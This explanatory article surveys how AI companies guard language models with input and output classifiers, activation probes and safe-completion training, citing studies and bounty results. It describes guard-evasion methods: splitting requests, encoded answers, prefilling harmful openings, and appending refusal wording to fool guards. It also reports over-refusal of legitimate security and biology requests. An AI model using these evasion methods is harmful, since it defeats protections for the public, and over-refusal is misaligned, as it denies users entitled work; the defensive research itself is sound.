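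An input guard reads the request before the assistant answers. An output guard reads the answer, and can do so while the assistant is still writing it. Each guard scores how likely the text is to be harmful, and the arbiter is usually just a threshold that blocks anything scoring above it. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its guards. Training starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The one for chemical weapons permits content about high-school chemistry but not about purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, combine them with known jailbreaks (ways of wording a request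 to get past safeguards), and add harmless text from other sources. They then fine-tune a language model to tell permitted content from forbidden content. Because the guard starts as a language model, it has the general knowledge it needs to judge harm. In the researchers' tests, larger guards caught more attacks at the same rate of false alarms.

After every token, the output guard gives a new score estimating whether the complete answer will be harmful. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the scores after four tokens would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.2. The answer stops at the third token, even though the next score would have been lower. Because a single high score is enough to stop the answer, training gradually shifts from correcting the score at each token separately to correcting the highest score so far.

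Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two guards and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point of extra refusals on ordinary multi-turn conversations.

### Rare harm and shared mistakes

Most people who use an assistant ask for nothing harmful, so even an accurate guard can be wrong most of the times it blocks something. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and a guard catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of its 1,098 blocks, or about 9%, are correct. In general, the share of correct blocks is

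πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Perfect detection would hardly change the 9%. Cutting false alarms to 0.05% would raise it to about two-thirds.

Adding a second guard helps only if it catches what the first one misses. If two guards each miss 5% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If they miss exactly the same requests, the figure stays at 5%. In between, with a correlation of ρ between their misses, both miss a share of

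0.0025 + 0.0475ρ.

At ρ = 0.5 this is 2.6%, more than ten times the figure for independent guards. The same calculation applies to a guard and the assistant's built-in refusal.

The arbiter's rule also affects the error rates. If either guard can block a request, fewer harmful requests get through, but more harmless ones are blocked. With independent errors and a 1% false alarm rate for each guard, the pair wrongly blocks 1.99% of harmless requests. If both guards must agree to block a request, false alarms fall to 0.01%, but the pair misses 9.75% of harmful requests.

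### Guards and built-in refusal on the same attacks

Anthropic tested an early pair of guards by offering outside testers up to $15,000 to break them. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every question in a dangerous field, here chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They submitted 113 reports, but none showed a method that got the guarded model to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

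Sharma and colleagues then ran a random tenth of the testers' prompts on four set-ups:

| Set-up | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Built-in refusal | about 14% |
| Built-in refusal and input guard | 2% |
| Built-in refusal and both guards | 0.5% |

Built-in refusal prevented only about one in eight of the attacks that worked without it. The input guard stopped about six in seven of the attacks that got past built-in refusal, and the output guard stopped three-quarters of the rest. Attacks rarely succeeded even against the unprotected model, probably because the testers had changed the questions so much that the answers no longer contained the forbidden details. No test used the guards without built-in refusal, so the results don't show how much built-in refusal adds once the guards are in place.

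These first guards were also far too strict to use, since they blocked about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version covering the same weapons let fewer of the attacks succeed and refused about 1.74% of traffic, though the testers had no chance to design attacks against it.

A further version, limited to chemical weapons, used smaller guards to protect Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Automated attacks of types the guards weren't trained on succeeded 86% of the time against built-in refusal alone and less than 5% of the time with guards. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the guards raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The increase in refusals was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

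This is strong evidence that adding these guards helps, but weaker evidence that the benefit comes from separating them from the assistant. The guards had trained on a large set of synthetic attacks in the field being tested, and none of the baselines was an assistant trained on the same examples. A fair test of the architecture would train the assistant on those examples too, then compare it with the guards at the same rate of over-refusal.

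Guards built for general use can add much less. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences on six open models from 2024, using openly unsafe requests without jailbreaks. One defence used LlamaGuard, Meta's general-purpose guard, to check the models' answers.

| Model | Unsafe requests accepted, built-in refusal only | With LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 18.1% | 20.1% |
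| Gemma-2-9B | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5% | 6.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.0% | 25.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 31.5% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 15.0% | 14.0% |

On average, the guard lowered acceptance by less than one percentage point. A guard that can only block answers cannot make a model accept more requests, so the two increases must come from random variation in the answers or their grading. That variation is about as large as most of the improvements.

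Self-Defend, which has a model examine the request before answering, did much better. It cut acceptance to 2% or less on five of the six models and to 8.5% on the other. But with Self-Defend, Gemma fully refused more than half of the safe requests in a test designed to provoke over-refusal. The safest method was therefore also one of the hardest to use, which would not have been clear from the rate of harmful answers alone.

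### Making guards cheaper

Anthropic's first guards checked the request and the answer separately, so neither guard could judge the two together. An attacker could exploit this by splitting a harmful request into pieces that each looked harmless, or by having the assistant answer in a code that made sense only alongside the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two guards with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request as the assistant writes.

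This guard used 50% more compute than the old pair, so the researchers put a smaller guard in front of it. The smaller guard checks every exchange and passes on about 10% of them. It can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a flag only sends the exchange to the larger guard. However, a harmful exchange that the smaller guard misses never reaches the larger one, so the smaller guard's threshold for flagging has to be low. Newer models and other engineering improvements also reduced the compute the guards needed. The new version of the larger guard, on its own, used a third as much as before. The total saving was 5.4-fold, so everything else, including the two-stage design, accounts for a factor of about 1.8.

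The final system replaces the small guard with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the assistant's internal activations. The system passes about 5.5% of exchanges to an external guard and combines the guard's score with the probe's.

| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Production requests refused | Guard computation (old pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output guards | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
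| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small guard, then large | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then external guard | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

One attack exposed a serious weakness by getting answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The new system clearly uses less computation than the old pair. If the old pair added about a quarter to the computation needed to run the assistant, as in the 2025 study, the new system adds less than 1%.

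The improvement in protection is less certain because the counts are small. At the old pair's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could be luck. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude, whose built-in refusals may differ. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

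Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 2025 study's 0.38%, but most of that drop happened before they changed the design. Their own version of the old pair already had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and the two systems in the middle of the table had lower rates than the final one. The rate counts all blocks, whether or not they were correct.

### Reading the assistant's own activations

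A probe falls between a guard and built-in refusal. It has its own objective and a few parameters of its own, but it uses the representation that the assistant has already computed. If ψ is the list of activations at a token, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

σ(w · ψ + b),

where w and b are learned and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

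The probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges, although a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. Ordinary training would push the probe to give such an opening a high score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put most of the weight on the tokens with the highest scores, so a low score for a harmless opening adds almost nothing to the training loss. They also average the scores over 16 tokens, which keeps one unusual token from blocking an answer. Removing either change made the probe perform worse.

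On about 7,000 recorded exchanges with testers, the probe stopped more attacks than the small external guard and almost as many as the larger one. Combining the probe with the larger guard worked better than combining the two external guards. The probe's scores were less correlated with the larger guard's scores than the two external guards' scores were with each other, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a second screen helps more when it makes different mistakes. But the researchers chose the weights for each combination on the test data itself, which may make the results look slightly better than they should. The probe also raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions.

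*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) used a probe to fix a weakness in built-in refusal. The models tested refused nearly all direct harmful requests in a standard test, but if an attacker supplied the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer, the refusal rate dropped below 10%. The models had learned to refuse at the start of an answer but had learned much less about stopping partway through.

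The activations still contained a clear sign of harm. At regular intervals, the method inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and a probe reads the activations there. The marker doesn't become part of the answer. On new conversations of the same kind, these probes were more than 99.5% accurate, much better than probes that read the latest word of the answer.

The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B. The first column gives the range over four sets of harmful answers that were already 500 tokens long. The other two columns use harmless questions from XSTest, which contains safe requests with alarming words, and MMLU, which contains exam questions in many subjects.

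| Method | Harmful answers stopped | Harmless XSTest requests refused or flagged | Harmless MMLU questions refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in refusal | 0–1.3% | 14.0% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.0–94.9% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 95.6–99.6% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
| Probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

The probe did better than both external guards in every column. Which guard raises fewer false alarms depends on the test, so a single over-refusal benchmark can mislead. The figures for the guards and the probe include only their own flags. In use, those flags would add to the 14.0% of XSTest requests that Gemma already refuses, and no guard can undo those refusals.

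The probe was also fast, taking about 25 milliseconds per check regardless of the answer's length. An external guard about the same size as the assistant took nearly 500 milliseconds for a 10,000-token answer. That gap applies to a guard that reprocesses the whole answer at every check. Anthropic's output guard stores its earlier calculations as the answer grows, so it would avoid much of this delay.

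Further training weakened the probe much less than it weakened built-in refusal. Zhang and colleagues took a version of Gemma that had learned to refuse partway through harmful answers and trained it on ordinary instructions. After just 50 steps, its refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. The probe still stopped more than 99% of such answers after 1,000 steps. The shared representation still encoded whether an answer was harmful, but the model had mostly stopped refusing in response.

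The shared representation also has drawbacks. A probe needs access to the model's activations, which many companies don't give to outside developers, and moving to a different model means training a new probe. The method detects harmful output only after it begins, so a few harmful words may reach the user first.

### Refusal wording as a false sign of safety

A guard can wrongly learn from its training data that a response is harmless if it looks like a refusal. Developers often build that data by giving the same harmful requests to one model with safety training and one without. The first mostly refuses and the second mostly complies, so nearly every refusal in the data is harmless. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that none of the 10,651 refusals of harmful requests in a widely used dataset had a "harmful" label.

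A guard trained on such data can learn that an apology means the answer is safe. To test this, Feng and colleagues added a stock refusal sentence to harmful answers and changed nothing else. WildGuard-7B, which was trained on that dataset, originally caught 67.4% of 282 harmful answers. With the refusal added, it missed more than half of the answers it had caught, or 37.7% of the full set. Adding unrelated or merely cautious sentences had almost no effect on it. The problem appeared to varying degrees across nine guards from six families, and smaller versions of a guard were generally more vulnerable than larger ones. This is a concern because small guards are cheaper to run, which gives developers good reason to choose them.

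This flaw could also make a guard miss some of the same harmful answers that the assistant's built-in refusal fails to prevent, which are the ones the guard most needs to catch. An assistant may open with a refusal and then give the harmful details anyway, and that opening makes a guard with this flaw more likely to let the answer through.

More varied training data seems to help. Two guards trained on a wider range of safe answers, including warnings and offers of other help, missed only about 5% after the same change. Guards already in use can also be repaired without retraining the whole guard. Feng and colleagues suppressed a small number of internal components associated with the shortcut. Across seven guards, this lowered the average share of newly missed answers from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the guards could still recognise genuine refusals.

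### Better built-in behaviour

A guard also needs to be compared with a model that refuses well, because models differ greatly in this ability. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models for both over-refusal and harmful answers. The table shows results for five of them on OR-Bench, which includes many harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones.

| Model | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused |
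|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-7B | 0.00% | 9.47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

Across all 21 models, harmful answers and over-refusal were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Qwen did better than Llama on both, and Airavata did badly on both, so a single network doesn't have to refuse many harmless requests to avoid answering harmful ones. Making a given model more cautious may still increase over-refusal, though. The figures for harmful answers also depended heavily on which language model did the grading, while those for over-refusal were stable.

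An external guard might help DeepSeek-R1-7B a lot, but it would add very little to Qwen-2.5-7B, at least on requests like these. It would not fix Airavata's over-refusal. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, a 2026 paper, found a similar pattern on benchmarks that included FalseReject, a set of harmless instructions that look malicious. Qwen3's over-refusal differed little between defences, apparently because most of it came from the model's own training.

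Built-in training can also produce answers that a simple guard cannot. Someone who asks how car thieves work may be worried about their own car. A guard can pass the assistant's answer or block it, but a well-trained assistant can describe common methods in broad terms and leave out the instructions. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, trained OpenAI's models to do this. Their method scores each answer for helpfulness, h, and safety, s, both between 0 and 1, and uses the product as the reward:

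r = h · s.

Suppose a detailed answer has helpfulness h = 1 and safety s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, whereas an equally weighted average would still give the dangerous answer 0.5. A single network can learn this nonlinear objective without separate modules. The helpfulness score also gives credit for explaining a refusal or suggesting a safe alternative, so the model can increase its reward even when it can't answer the question.

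Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. One learned to refuse or comply depending on the request, and the other learned to give safe completions. On requests related to illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, with the rest tied. In an automated test on 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two models were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

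Safety fell slightly on openly malicious requests in the illicit category, though the harmful answers tended to be less severe. The comparison didn't include a guard or test how well either model withstands determined attackers, but it does show that a refusal-trained assistant is a weak baseline. Constitutional Classifiers were first tested before this work, and their gains might be smaller or larger over an assistant trained with the newer method.

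### Changing the safeguards without changing the model

A guard can also pass a request to another model instead of refusing it. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its guards sent flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Users still got an answer, so a false alarm did less harm and the company could set a strict threshold. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch.

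Because the guards are separate, Anthropic could keep adjusting them after launch. After a jailbreak technique led the US government to place export controls on the model, Fable 5 returned with a new guard that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, 1 July 2026). At launch, the guards also caught almost all questions about biology, including harmless ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic then rewrote the guard's constitution with advice from experts, produced new training data and retrained the guard, which reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Professional work in areas such as virology still triggered the guard.

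A written constitution also makes a guard easier to audit, because outsiders can read which kinds of content it should block. They still have to test the guard, since reading a rule against harmful answers wouldn't have revealed the problem with refusal wording. The surrounding software needs testing too. During the bounty programme for Anthropic's early guards, one apparent universal jailbreak depended on a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output guard had flagged the answer.

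Replacing a guard changes the balance between missing unsafe cases and refusing harmless ones. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety*, a 2025 paper on research assistants, tested different guards with the same assistant. With GPT-4o as the guard, the system defended against 53.6% of unsafe cases and wrongly refused 3.7% of harmless ones. With GPT-5, the figures were 62.5% and 5.9%. Neither guard is better on both measures, so the choice depends on how serious each error is.

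Separate safeguards also let a company treat users differently, which is useful in cybersecurity because defenders and attackers often ask the same questions. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that language models refused 43.8% of legitimate requests for help making systems more secure. When users said they were authorised to do the work, models refused more often, perhaps because attackers make the same claim. An assistant usually can't verify that claim from a conversation, but a company can check who its customers are and then loosen the guard model's restrictions for them.

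Anthropic sells its most capable model in this way. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. With built-in refusal alone, Anthropic would need either two differently trained versions or a model that responds reliably to some proof of permission.

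Selling the same model with and without a guard also lets people measure how much the guard lowers performance. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in the previous release, Fable 5.1, the guarded version, scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The blog post attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards triggered by unrelated tasks. It also reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack ran on the weaker model that receives flagged requests. Sending requests to another model therefore limits harm only to the extent that the other model is less capable or has good safeguards of its own.

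All these advantages hold only if the company runs the model itself. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave out the guard or the probe, which takes even less effort than training away built-in refusal.
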